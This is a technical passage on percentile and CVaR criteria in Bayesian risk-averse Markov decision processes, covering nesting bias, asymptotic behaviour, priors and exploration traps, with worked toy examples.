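A common way around the hardness is to maximize a lower bound instead. A robust MDP has a set of plausible kernels, called an ambiguity set, and its solution is the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. If the set has posterior probability $1-\alpha$, this worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's α-quantile.

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) takes this approach. Solving a robust MDP is itself NP-hard for arbitrary sets of plausible transition probabilities, but it becomes tractable if the set is rectangular, meaning that the plausible probabilities for each state and action do not depend on those for any other. The drawback is that the worst case then combines the worst probabilities in every state at once, however unlikely that combination is. The paper also bounds how much worse the resulting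 policy can be than the best percentile policy.

The sets can be needlessly large too. The usual choice is a Bayesian credible region, which contains the unknown probabilities with a given posterior probability. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, find that such regions often produce overly conservative policies. Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose an action has ten possible next states and the posterior is roughly normal. An ellipsoid with 90% probability then extends 3.8 standard deviations from the mean in every direction. But for a given value function, the agent only needs protection against errors that lower the expected next-state value, and the 0.1-quantile of that value lies 1.28 standard deviations below its mean. Lobo and colleagues therefore use value at risk inside the dynamic program instead of explicit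 sets. This implicitly creates much smaller sets.

### The nested value as a lower bound

The quantile BR-MDP also takes its quantile inside the dynamic program, and Song and colleagues prove how its value relates to the whole-policy quantile. Let $S$ be the number of states and set

$$\bar\alpha = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/S}.$$

Their proposition is that, for any fixed policy whose value has a continuous posterior distribution, the nested value at level $\bar\alpha$ is at most the whole-policy quantile at level $\alpha$.

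The proof is short. Write $U$ for the nested value function at level $\bar\alpha$. By the definition of a quantile, the following inequality holds in any one state with posterior probability at least $1-\bar\alpha$:

$$r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma P_{s,\pi(s)}^{\top}U \;\ge\; U(s).$$

The posteriors for different states are independent, so the inequality holds in all $S$ states at once with probability at least $(1-\bar\alpha)^S = 1-\alpha$. When it does, one ordinary Bellman backup under the kernel $P$ does not lower $U$ in any state. Because the backup is monotone, further backups cannot lower it either, and they converge to the policy's value under $P$. Hence $V_P^{\pi} \ge U$ in every state, with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

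The guarantee also holds for the policy that optimizes the nested criterion, because the agent computes that policy from the posterior alone. For optimism, by a symmetric argument, the nested value at level $\alpha^{1/S}$ is an upper bound on the whole-policy α-quantile.

The correction to the level is large. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the nested level must be $1 - 0.9^{1/16} \approx 0.0066$ for 16 states and about 0.0001 for 1,000 states. States whose transition probabilities the agent already knows do not count towards $S$, because the inequality is certain to hold there.

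### How much nesting exaggerates

The proposition has to hold for every posterior, even very awkward ones. For a smooth posterior, we can derive the typical gap between the two numbers, to first order, from their definitions.

Let $\tau(s)$ be the posterior standard deviation of the expected next-state value in state $s$ under the policy, and let $d(s)$ be the expected number of visits to $s$ from the start, with later visits discounted. Write $z_\alpha$ for the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is −1.28 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Each nested backup in $s$ shifts the value by about $\gamma z_\alpha \tau(s)$ from its risk-neutral level, and these shifts add up along the way:

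$$\text{nested shift} \approx \gamma z_\alpha \sum_s d(s)\,\tau(s).$$

For the whole-policy quantile, an error in the probabilities of state $s$ changes the start value by $\gamma d(s)$ times the error in the expected next-state value. Since the errors in different states are independent, their variances add, as they do in the approximation to the posterior variance of a policy's value that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues reproduce. The shift is therefore

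$$\text{whole-policy shift} \approx \gamma z_\alpha \sqrt{\sum_s d(s)^2\,\tau(s)^2}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the nested shift is between 1 and $\sqrt{S}$ times as large as the whole-policy shift. The ratio is $\sqrt{S}$ when all states contribute equally and 1 when a single state accounts for all the uncertainty. Repeated visits to the same state do not widen the gap, because $d(s)$ counts them in both formulas.

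Suppose the robot's route has 16 districts instead of two, each with the same Beta(3, 3) posterior.

| How the agent scores the 16-district route | Value |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 80 |
| Whole-policy 0.1-quantile | 70.3 |
| Nested value at level 0.1 | 39.5 |
| Nested value at level 0.0066, the proven lower bound | 14.6 |

At level 0.1, nesting lowers the value by 40.5, while the whole-policy quantile lowers it by 9.7. The ratio is 4.2, close to $\sqrt{16}$. To get 70.3 by nesting, the robot would need a level of about 0.39, which hardly sounds cautious. Nesting amplifies optimism in the same way. At level 0.9, the nested value is 120.5, while the whole-policy quantile is 89.7.

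On the 16-district route, the nested value at level 0.1 is 39.5, and the probability that the policy's true value is at least that high is above 99.9999%. So a nested level of 0.1 does not mean there is a 90% probability that the policy is worth at least its nested value.

The probability can also be far below 90%. Suppose the posterior for each district gives 92% probability to kernels under which the robot earns 5 there on average, and 8% to kernels under which it loses 100. The 0.1-quantile for a single district is 5, so the nested value of the route is 80. But the chance that none of the 16 districts is bad is only $0.92^{16}$, or 26%. The whole-policy 0.1-quantile is −235, the return with three bad districts. At level 0.0066, the nested backup accounts for the 8% risk in each district, and the lower bound holds.

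This example also shows that we cannot raise the level in the proposition without further assumptions about the posterior. For any level above $\bar\alpha$, we could give each state a probability of disaster slightly below that level, and the nested value would not reflect the disaster in any state. A Dirichlet posterior whose prior parameters are all 1 has no such isolated disasters, so at low levels it usually behaves more like the smooth example.

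When CVaR replaces the quantile, nesting can only err by overstating the risk. Lin and colleagues show for a three-stage problem that the nested CVaR of a cost is at least as high as the CVaR of the total, because the CVaR of a cost is never lower than its mean. This inequality compares two scores for the same policy, so it gives no reason to expect the policy chosen by nesting to perform better, although they present it as an advantage of nesting.

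### Objections to nesting, and the replies

Benyamine and colleagues acknowledge that nested measures make dynamic programming possible again but produce criteria that are harder to interpret. A whole-policy quantile has a plain meaning in terms of probability, but a nested value is a quantile of an average of quantiles, and so on through the later steps, so no single probability corresponds to it.

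The nested value can also depend on the order in which things happen. Suppose the robot earns 10 from a delivery if a road is open and the customer is at home, nothing if the road is open and the customer is out, and 5 elsewhere if the road is closed. The probability $p$ that the road is open and the probability $q$ that the customer is at home both have the posterior Beta(3, 3). The expected payment is $10pq + 5(1-p)$ whether the robot first checks the road or first phones the customer, so the order has no effect on the whole-policy quantile. At level 0.1, however, the nested value is 3.1 if the robot checks the road first and 2.5 if it phones first. After the robot phones, an open road raises the expected payment if the customer is at home and lowers it if the customer is out. The nested calculation therefore uses a low $p$ when the customer is at home and a high $p$ when the customer is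 out, even though the road is the same.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, studied how nested caution builds up when the risk comes from chance in a known environment. In one example, each stage gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The CVaR at level 0.1 of a single stage is −1, so four stages have a nested value of −4, even though the CVaR of their total is about +0.9. They point out that nested CVaR does not account for how much bad luck has already occurred. Because chance is independent from one step to the next, this exaggeration grows with the number of steps, whereas under posterior uncertainty it grows with the number of uncertain states, which is a milder problem for an agent that keeps returning to the same few states.

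One defense of nesting is that it makes plans time-consistent, which was Lin and colleagues' original motivation. This defense is weaker for Song and colleagues' quantile BR-MDP, because its agent plans with a fixed posterior and new data can lead it to abandon the plan anyway.

The stronger defense of nesting is that it makes the problem tractable, since value iteration converges. An agent can also use nesting only to find a policy, and then estimate its whole-policy quantile by sampling kernels. Song and colleagues do this in a test on FrozenLake, a small grid world. This gives a proper probability statement about the policy, although another policy may have a higher quantile.

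Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, keep the nesting but use two risk measures at each step, an inner one for chance under a given kernel and an outer one for uncertainty about the kernel. Their example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution exactly. The policymaker could pool both kinds of uncertainty and take the worst 5% of the mixture, or compute the average income of the poorest 5% under each plausible distribution and then average over the worst half of those distributions. Han and colleagues consider the second approach fairer and more rational, and argue that modelling the two kinds of uncertainty separately is more intuitive and easier to interpret.

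The quantile BR-MDP has the same two layers, with the mean as the inner measure and a quantile as the outer one. Their theory does not cover it because it requires both measures to be coherent, and a quantile in general is not. Their framework does cover CVaR, which can make an agent cautious about random outcomes as well as about its uncertainty over the kernel.

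## How the effect fades as data accumulate

With enough data, every quantile of the posterior is close to the true value, so the choice of level stops mattering. Song and colleagues prove how fast this happens for a fixed policy $\pi$. The agent computes the policy's nested value at level $\alpha$ from its posterior, and they derive the approximate distribution of the difference between this value and the true value $V^{\pi}$ when the agent has seen many transitions.

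### The size of the shift

Consider a single state $s$ that the agent has left $n_s$ times under the policy. The one-step adjustment is the posterior quantile of the expected next-state value minus the true expectation. When $n_s$ is large, it is approximately

$$b(s) \approx (z_\alpha + Z_s)\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}_{s'}[V^{\pi}(s')]}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_{s'}[V^{\pi}(s')]$ is the standard deviation of the next state's value under the true kernel and $z_\alpha$ is again the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. $Z_s$ is a standard normal variable that represents luck in the data.

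The average adjustment is therefore $z_\alpha$ times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes four times as many visits. It has the same sign as $z_\alpha$, which is negative when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, positive when it is above, and zero at 0.5, where the quantile behaves like the posterior mean. The adjustment is larger when $\alpha$ is further from 0.5, for rarely visited states, and for actions whose outcomes vary a lot in value.

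For the whole value function, let $N$ be the total number of transitions, $\bar n_s$ the long-run share of them that start in $s$, and $P_\pi$ the true transition matrix under the policy. The theorem is

$$\sqrt{N}\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)\,(V^{\pi}_{\phi,\alpha}-V^{\pi}) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{N}\big(\gamma z_\alpha \sigma_\pi,\; \mathrm{diag}(\gamma^2\sigma_\pi^2)\big), \qquad \sigma_\pi(s) = \frac{\mathrm{sd}_{s'}[V^{\pi}(s')]}{\sqrt{\bar n_s}},$$

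where the arrow means that the distribution of the left side approaches the normal distribution on the right. To get the difference in value itself, one multiplies by the inverse matrix $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} = I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$ Its entry for $s$ and $s'$ is the discounted number of visits to $s'$ from a start in $s$, as in the earlier formula for the nested shift.

For the delivery robot that always tours, this number is 4/3 for visits to the depot when it starts there. If $p = 0.75$, the average one-step adjustment after 80 tours is −0.62 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Multiplying by $\gamma = 0.5$ and by 4/3 gives −0.41, which lowers the value of touring from 5.0 to 4.6, compared with the exact posterior quantile of 4.5. The values of the two sites drop by half as much, about 0.2, although there is no uncertainty about where the robot goes from either site. With $\gamma$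 close to 1, the accumulated shift can be much larger, up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest one-step adjustment.

We can check the one-step formula on the action that leads to a state worth either 0 or 10. Suppose exactly half its outcomes have been good and $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Visits | Exact shift | Shift from the formula | Agent's estimate of next-state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.5 | −3.2 | 2.5 |
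| 40 | −0.98 | −1.01 | 4.0 |
| 400 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 4.7 |

The formula's value is too large by a quarter after four visits and very close after 40. But if the agent knows that the alternative is worth 4.5, it still rejects the uncertain action after 40 visits and accepts it only from about 160 visits on. If the alternative were worth 4.9, the agent would need about 4,100 visits to switch, because detecting a difference in value one fifth as large takes 25 times as much data.

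The share of good outcomes varies from one data set to another. Suppose that many agents each try this action 40 times and that its true success probability is one half. The averages they observe have a standard deviation of 0.79, almost as large as the shift. This scatter comes from the outcomes, so $\alpha$ does not affect it. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 increases every agent's estimate by about 2 but leaves the spread of the estimates unchanged. This is why $\alpha$ appears in the mean of the limiting distribution but not in its variance.

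In the limit, the posterior's width equals the scatter of the estimates over repeated data sets, so the level $\alpha$ is also the frequency with which the one-step estimate exceeds the truth. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the estimate is too high for about 90% of these agents. For a policy that passes through many uncertain states, the frequency is more extreme because nesting exaggerates the shift.

If an action always leads to the same next state, the standard deviation in the formula is zero, and the shift fades in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If that state is the one worth 10, the shift at $\alpha = 0.1$ is −0.55 after 40 visits and −0.06 after 400. Even the 0.9-quantile is slightly below 10, since no kernel in the posterior can give an expected value above 10.

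### How the proof works

The first step is to show that the Dirichlet posterior for a state-action pair approaches a normal distribution as the number of visits $n$ grows. The posterior concentrates around the observed transition frequencies, and its covariance matches their sampling covariance. This is a case of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Successor states that never occur do not affect the limit, because the posterior probability of reaching them shrinks like $1/n$.

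If a distribution approaches a normal one, its α-quantile approaches the normal α-quantile. The α-quantile of $P^{\top}V$ therefore equals the observed average next-state value plus $z_\alpha$ standard deviations, plus an error that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The observed average also has an error. The transitions are not independent, because they come from one long trajectory in which each starts where the last one ended. However, given everything that came before, the deviation of each next-state value from its expectation is zero on average. The martingale central limit theorem therefore applies, and the errors are normal in the limit. They are also independent across states in the limit, since each transition starts in only one state.

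What remains is to get from single steps to the value function. Subtracting the true Bellman equation from the quantile one gives

$$(I-\gamma P_\pi)(V^{\pi}_{\phi,\alpha}-V^{\pi}) = \gamma\, b + R,$$

where $b$ contains the adjustments computed with the true value function. The remainder $R$ arises because the agent applies its quantile to $V^{\pi}_{\phi,\alpha}$ instead of $V^{\pi}$. By the contraction property, the two value functions differ by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest adjustment, so their difference is also of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. The main parts of $R$ multiply this difference by another quantity of that order, and the product is negligible.

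### From one decision to many, and from quantiles to tail averages

The formula for one step goes back to Wu and colleagues, who derived it for problems with a single decision. Let $H(\theta)$ be the expected reward of a fixed decision when the unknown parameter is $\theta$, and $\theta^c$ the true parameter. After $n$ independent observations, the posterior quantile satisfies

$$\sqrt{n}\,\big\{\rho^{\alpha}[H(\theta)] - H(\theta^c)\big\} \Rightarrow \mathcal{N}(z_\alpha\sigma,\ \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma^2 = \nabla H(\theta^c)^{\top} I(\theta^c)^{-1}\nabla H(\theta^c).$$

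Here $I(\theta^c)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation tells us about the parameter, and $\nabla H$ measures how strongly the reward depends on the parameter. For the action with outcomes 0 and 10, $H = 10p$ and $I = 1/(p(1-p))$, so $\sigma^2 = 100\,p(1-p)$, the variance of the next-state value.

For the posterior mean, the limit has the same variance and is centred on zero. Subtracting a multiple of the posterior variance from the mean gives the same limit, because the variance shrinks like $1/n$ and its effect disappears sooner than a quantile's. If we choose the multiple so that the penalty equals the 0.1-quantile's after four visits, it is about a seventh as large as the quantile's after 400 visits.

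*Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (Cakmak, Wu and Zhou, 2020) summarizes another result from this theory, which is that the decisions that are optimal under the mean, the mean with a variance term, the quantile or CVaR all approach decisions that are optimal for the true distribution as the data grow. The observations in that setting don't depend on the decisions, so excessive caution delays the right decision but cannot prevent it.

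Wang and Zhou proved the corresponding theorem for MDPs with CVaR in 2025. It has the same form and variance, and only the average shift differs. When we convert their levels, $z_\alpha$ becomes $-\varphi(z_\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The table below gives the average one-step shift in standard deviations.

| Level α | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.33 | −2.67 |
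| 0.1 | −1.28 | −1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | +1.28 | −0.19 |
| 0.99 | +2.33 | −0.03 |

Averaging over the worst tenth of cases has a stronger effect than using the 0.1-quantile. With plenty of data, an agent that averages over the worst quarter is about as cautious as one that uses the 0.1-quantile. On the cautious side, the two measures then differ mostly in scale, because the posterior is close to normal and has no heavy tail of very bad outcomes.

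Wang and Zhou also tested their theorem numerically on FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid where a player slips on ice and can get stuck in holes. They followed the policy that is optimal in the true environment, collected between 10,000 and 1,000,000 transitions along a single trajectory, and computed the CVaR value with 5,000 posterior samples. They repeated this 500 times. As the data sets grew, the distribution of the scaled error in one state's value approached the normal distribution that the theorem predicts.

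The data in this test did not meet the conditions of Wang and Zhou's theorem, which assumes independent samples for every state-action pair. Song and colleagues later removed that assumption in their theorem for the quantile. The test provides little evidence about early learning, because even its smallest data set is more than twice as long as the FrozenLake runs in which Song and colleagues test their learning algorithm. Those runs last 4,500 steps, an average of about 70 for each of the 64 state-action pairs, and an agent visits some pairs more often than others.

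### A bound for any number of visits

For smaller samples there is a guarantee that does not rely on a normal approximation. Song and colleagues bound the distance between the posterior quantile and the posterior mean, for any value function with values between 0 and $R$:

$$\rho^{\alpha}(P^{\top}V) - \bar P^{\top}V \le R\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}{n+S}}, \qquad \bar P^{\top}V - \rho^{\alpha}(P^{\top}V) \le R\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}}{n+S}}.$$

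Here $n$ is the visit count of the state-action pair, $S$ is the number of states, and $\bar P$ is the posterior mean of the transition probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1, one can take $R = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The first inequality bounds the optimism from a high quantile level, and the second bounds the caution from a low one. Both hold because the tails of a Dirichlet distribution are no heavier than those of a suitable normal distribution.

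For the action with outcomes 0 and 10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is 8.8 after four visits, 3.3 after 40 and 1.1 after 400, more than three times the true distance each time. It is loose because it uses only the range of the values and allows for a standard deviation twice the largest that this range permits. It also replaces the normal quantile 1.28 with $\sqrt{2\ln 10} = 2.15$. The bound does hold at every visit count, including zero, and for the value function that the agent uses. That makes it suitable for proofs about learning algorithms, although it does not account for the error of the posterior mean.

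Because of the logarithm, it is also hard to stop the effect from fading by choosing a more extreme level. To keep the shift at −2.5 after 400 visits, the agent would need a level below $10^{-27}$.

### When the agent chooses its own data

The theorem on quantile values assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy and that every state keeps a positive share of the visits. A learner that replans meets neither assumption, because it changes its policy when the scores change and may stop trying an action altogether. The cautious robot stopped after eight tours, although another twelve with the same success rate would have raised its touring score above 4.

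Choosing the action with the highest score also biases that score upward. Suppose ten actions each lead to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent has tried each action 40 times. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a single score averages about 4.0, below the true value of 5, but the highest of the ten averages about 5.2. The agent can therefore overestimate its chosen action even at a cautious level. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires a policy that does not depend on the data.

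Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, study which parts of the classical theory still hold when a learner picks its own observations. They consider bandits, which are MDPs with a single state whose actions are called arms, and some problems with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. A Bayesian can calculate the posterior as usual in these cases, because the learner's rule for choosing actions depends only on past data and so cancels out. For bandits, they prove that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the usual estimate, provided that the learner keeps returning to every arm and the prior is reasonably smooth.

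However, the estimate itself may not be normally distributed. Statisticians usually require stability for normality, which for a bandit means that the number of visits to each arm becomes predictable as the experiment grows. Stability can fail when two arms are equally good, because chance continues to determine how the learner divides its visits. Du and colleagues cite a proof that the sample means of two equal arms do not become normal under batched Thompson sampling. The posterior then looks like the textbook one and the prior no longer matters, but a 90% interval may not contain the true value in 90% of repeated experiments.

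For the quantile BR-MDP, the normal limit of the posterior and the expansion of its quantile therefore need only a growing number of visits to the pair, but the limit theorem for the observed frequencies also needs the visit shares to converge. If they don't, the one-step estimate of an agent with $\alpha = 0.9$ still has a 90% posterior probability of being high enough. If the agent's prior is right, this probability is correct on average over the environments that the prior allows, but it may not match the frequency in each particular environment. Du and colleagues do not treat MDPs with Dirichlet posteriors, so the size of the discrepancy there remains open.

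Adaptive learning also slows the fading. Bandit algorithms with the lowest possible regret try an inferior arm only about $\log t$ times in $t$ steps. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 the logarithm doubles, so the quantile's effect on that arm shrinks by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 32 if the agent had tried the arm in a constant share of steps. How fast the effect fades depends on how often the agent has tried that particular action, which its total experience may not reflect.

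### What the prior contributes

Song and colleagues assume a uniform Dirichlet prior and note that any fixed prior with positive parameters gives the same limit. This is correct, but when there are many states the prior can dominate for a long time. From the variance formula for the Dirichlet distribution, which Wu and colleagues use in one of their examples, the posterior standard deviation of the expected next-state value is

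$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}_{\bar P}[V]}{\sqrt{n+S+1}}.$$

Before the first visit, the spread is therefore smaller than the standard deviation of the next-state value by a factor of $\sqrt{S+1}$. Suppose there are 100 states, half of them worth 0 and half worth 10. The expected next-state value of an untried action then has a 0.1-quantile of 4.4 and a 0.9-quantile of 5.6. An agent that knows that only two next states are possible, one worth 0 and the other 10, has the same distribution after 98 visits split evenly between them. In the 100-state case, the prior alone removes most of the difference between caution and optimism before the agent has any data about the action.

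The prior also biases the posterior mean. Suppose that only one of the 100 states is worth 10 and the others are worth 0, and that the agent has tried an action 20 times and reached the good state every time. Its posterior mean for the next-state value is 1.75, and even the 0.9-quantile is only 2.2. This bias fades like $S/n$ and the effect of the quantile like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bias generally becomes the smaller of the two only once the visits to the state-action pair are well above $S^2$, which is 10,000 in this example.

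Designers can reduce the problem by giving positive parameters only to next states that are physically possible, or by using parameters much smaller than 1. With a parameter of 0.01 for each of the 100 states, the posterior mean after the same 20 visits is 9.5. Such a prior also assumes that each action has few possible outcomes. Du and colleagues similarly warn that, in bandits where a good algorithm visits some arms only logarithmically often, the prior's influence can fade just as slowly, and a wrong prior may not be harmless in a finite experiment.

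### Wrong models and changing environments

All these limits assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible and that it stays the same. Wu and colleagues state the first condition explicitly, as do Wang and Zhou. A separate Dirichlet distribution for every state-action pair allows any fixed transition kernel on the given states, but the first condition can still fail if the description of the states leaves out something important.

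Suppose 90% of the robot's tours succeed on weekdays and 20% at weekends, and its state does not include the day. After 1,000 tours spread evenly over the week, the posterior for $p$ is narrow and centred on 0.70. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the robot scores touring at 4.5 and tours every day, even at weekends, when local work would be much better. More data make the posterior narrower but bring it no closer to the true success rate on weekdays or at weekends. A low quantile gives no protection here, because the posterior captures only uncertainty about the average success rate.

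Models that share parameters between states carry a similar risk. In their learning experiments on FrozenLake, Wang and Zhou assume the same slipping probabilities everywhere on the ice, so each step gives information about the rest of it and the posterior narrows quickly. If one square behaved differently, the agent would soon be confident and wrong about it. Separate posteriors for each state-action pair avoid that mistake but need data on every pair, so the effect of the quantile lasts longer.

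When $p$ changes, a robot with more past data takes longer to adapt, and a low $\alpha$ shortens the delay by a smaller proportion. Suppose $p$ has been 0.75 for 80 tours, with 60 successes, and then drops to 0.3. If 30% of the following tours succeed, a robot that uses the posterior mean needs about 40 more tours before it switches to local work. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it needs 19, roughly half as many, and at $\alpha = 0.9$ it needs about 65. After 800 tours at the old rate, the robot needs 400 more with the mean and 330 with $\alpha = 0.1$.

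According to Song and colleagues, robust reinforcement learning, which plans for the worst kernel in an ambiguity set, is aimed mainly at wrong models. A set of fixed size keeps protecting the agent however much data it has, but it also keeps the agent conservative if the model is right. Another remedy is to give old data less weight. If the robot multiplies its counts by 0.99 before adding each new tour, their total never exceeds about 100, and the posterior never becomes narrower than about 100 tours would make it. The quantile level therefore always keeps some influence.

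## What a low quantile protects against, and how it can stop learning

The effect of the quantile fades only where the agent collects data, and a cautious agent may never collect the data that would change its decision. Song and colleagues use two small MDPs to separate the benefit of a low quantile from the harm it can do. In both, the agent knows the rewards, and its posterior allows only two transition kernels, a good one and a bad one. Their results cover a range of values, but in the examples here the discount factor is 0.9, the good kernel has a posterior probability of 80%, and a safe action gives a reward of 0.3 per step.

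### A safe action and a risky one

In the first example, the safe action leaves the agent where it is, so taking it forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The risky action gives no immediate reward and moves the agent to one of two states it can never leave. Under the good kernel, it reaches a state with a reward of 1 on every later step, and under the bad kernel, one with a reward of −1, so the risky action is worth 9 or −9.

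An agent that plans with the posterior mean values the risky action at 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 = 5.4 and takes it. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent instead uses the 0.1-quantile of the next state's value. This quantile is −10 because the bad state has a 20% probability, so the agent values the risky action at −9 and takes the safe one. The table gives the regret of each choice, measured once, from the initial state.

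| Choice | Good kernel (80%) | Bad kernel (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean: take the risk | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |
| α = 0.1: stay safe | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |

Caution halves the largest possible regret and doubles the average.

To express this benefit, Song and colleagues define posterior downside exposure. A policy has $(\beta, \Lambda)$-posterior downside exposure if its regret from the initial state is $\Lambda$ or more with posterior probability at least $\beta$. For any $\Lambda$ above 6 and up to 12, the risky policy's regret reaches the threshold with probability 20%, and the cautious policy's never does. The comparison reverses at $\Lambda = 5$, where the probability is still 20% for the risky policy but 80% for the cautious one.

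Maximizing a low quantile is also different from minimizing regret. If the bad state gives a reward of −0.1 per step instead of −1, the risky action is worth −0.9 under the bad kernel, and taking it has a regret of at most 3.9. Staying safe can still have a regret of 6. But the agent at $\alpha = 0.1$ still stays safe because −0.9 is less than the safe action's value of 3, and its choice now has both the larger worst-case regret and the larger average regret. The quantile limits how low the value can be under bad kernels but doesn't measure the value lost by being cautious under good ones.

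*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI systems that learn from human preferences, where the reward is uncertain. It argues for minimizing worst-case regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same plausible reward. In the paper's experiments, maximizing worst-case value was systematically too pessimistic.

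The case for a low quantile is much stronger when the agent cannot undo its early mistakes. The mistake in the first example does so much harm because it is permanent. Suppose instead that the bad state gives a reward of −1 once and then returns the agent to the start. Trying the risky action under the bad kernel then has a value of −0.9 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.53, only 1.47 less than staying safe. The agent at $\alpha = 0.1$ still refuses the risky action, giving up an 80% chance of gaining 6 to avoid a 20% chance of losing 1.47.

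### The self-confirming trap

In the second example, the agent can find out which kernel is the true one. The safe action again gives a reward of 0.3 and leaves the agent at the start. An exploratory action gives no reward and leads to one diagnostic state under the good kernel and to another under the bad one, so trying it once reveals the true kernel. From either diagnostic state, the agent can collect 0.3 per step forever or move, with no immediate reward, to a permanent state that gives 1 per step under the good kernel and 0 under the bad one.

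If the kernel is good, exploring and then continuing is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, compared with 3 for staying at the start. If it is bad, the agent can explore and then take the safe reward, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it loses at most 0.3 by exploring.

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the agent never explores. Because it plans with a fixed posterior, it gives the bad kernel a probability of 20% even in the diagnostic states, although reaching one would reveal which kernel is true. It scores going on from there at 0, so it plans to take the safe reward there instead and values exploring at 2.7. The safe action at the start scores 3, so the agent chooses that. This action has the same outcome under both kernels, so the agent learns nothing from it, as with the delivery robot's local work, and keeps choosing it. Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap. If the kernel is good, the gap in value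 is 8.1 − 3 = 5.1 at every step, and the regret after $T$ steps is $5.1\,T$.

Each of those gaps covers the whole discounted future, so their sum overstates the agent's lost reward. An agent that explored immediately would earn 1 per step from the third step on, 0.7 more than the trapped agent. Both the sum of the gaps and the lost reward grow linearly with time.

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.20 to 0.21, still well below the median, would be enough to make the agent explore. The bad kernel has a posterior probability of exactly 20%, so the quantile of the final state's value jumps from 0 to 10 once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2. The agent then values exploring at 8.1 and does it on the first step.

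With a Dirichlet posterior, the score changes smoothly with the quantile level $\alpha$, but the decision still has a threshold. Before its first tour, the delivery robot has a uniform distribution for $p$ and scores touring at $20\alpha/3$. Local work is worth 4, so the robot makes a first tour only if $\alpha$ is above 0.6.

The trap can also occur at higher levels. If two of the first four tours succeed, the posterior mean value of touring is 3.3, and a robot that acts on the mean stays at the depot permanently, even if $p$ is really 0.75. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the robot stops touring if its first two tours both fail, which has probability 1/16 when $p$ is 0.75. A low level makes the trap much more likely. In RiverSwim, a chain of states with its main reward at the far end, a low level can keep the agent near the start.

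The trap also depends on the safe action being uninformative. If data arrive regardless of what the agent does, as in the single-decision problems of Bayesian risk optimization, caution can delay the right decision but not prevent it.

### Counting the value of information

Bayes-adaptive planning deals with the second example directly, because the plan includes what the agent will learn. The Bellman equation for this kind of planning is

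$$V(s,\phi) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P_{\phi}(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s',\phi') \Big\},$$

where $\bar P_\phi$ is the posterior mean kernel and $\phi'$ the posterior after the agent has seen the transition to $s'$. After exploring, the agent will know the kernel. It will go on if the kernel is good, which is worth 9 from the diagnostic state, and take the safe reward if it is bad, which is worth 3. Exploring is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3) = 7.02, well above 3.

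An agent that uses the posterior mean but keeps the posterior fixed also explores, because it values exploring at 6.48. It plans to continue from either diagnostic state because it does not anticipate having learned anything by then. Its valuation therefore omits the 0.54 gained from being able to stop after bad news.

In the first example, Bayes-adaptive planning values the risky action at 5.4, the same as the posterior mean, because the agent learns the truth too late to act on it. A Bayes-adaptive agent therefore takes the risk. It explores for good reasons, but maximizing an average does not specifically protect it against the 20% chance of a regret of 12.

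Combining Bayes-adaptive planning with a low quantile does not achieve both in the second example. The plan to explore and then act on the result is worth 8.1 with probability 80% and 2.7 with probability 20%, so its 0.1-quantile is 2.7, and the agent prefers the certain 3. Reapplying the quantile at each step with the posterior as part of the state, as Lin and colleagues do with their risk measures, leads to the same choice. Planning with a fixed posterior is therefore only part of the problem. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent will not risk losing 0.3 for an 80% chance of gaining 5.1, however well it foresees what it would learn.

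Bayes-adaptive planning can stop learning too. For the robot that has succeeded on two of four tours, local work is worth 4. Going on one more tour and then choosing the better option forever would be worth only 3.56, even if that tour revealed $p$ exactly. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later benefits of knowing $p$ are too small to change the choice. So the Bayes-adaptive robot also stays at the depot, and if $p$ is 0.75 its regret grows by 1 per step. It maximizes expected discounted reward under its prior, which does not always require eventually finding the best policy.

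A designer who wants early caution and eventual learning can raise the quantile level as learning proceeds, as Song and colleagues do. Other methods start from worst-case planning and add a separate incentive to explore.

### Worst-case planning

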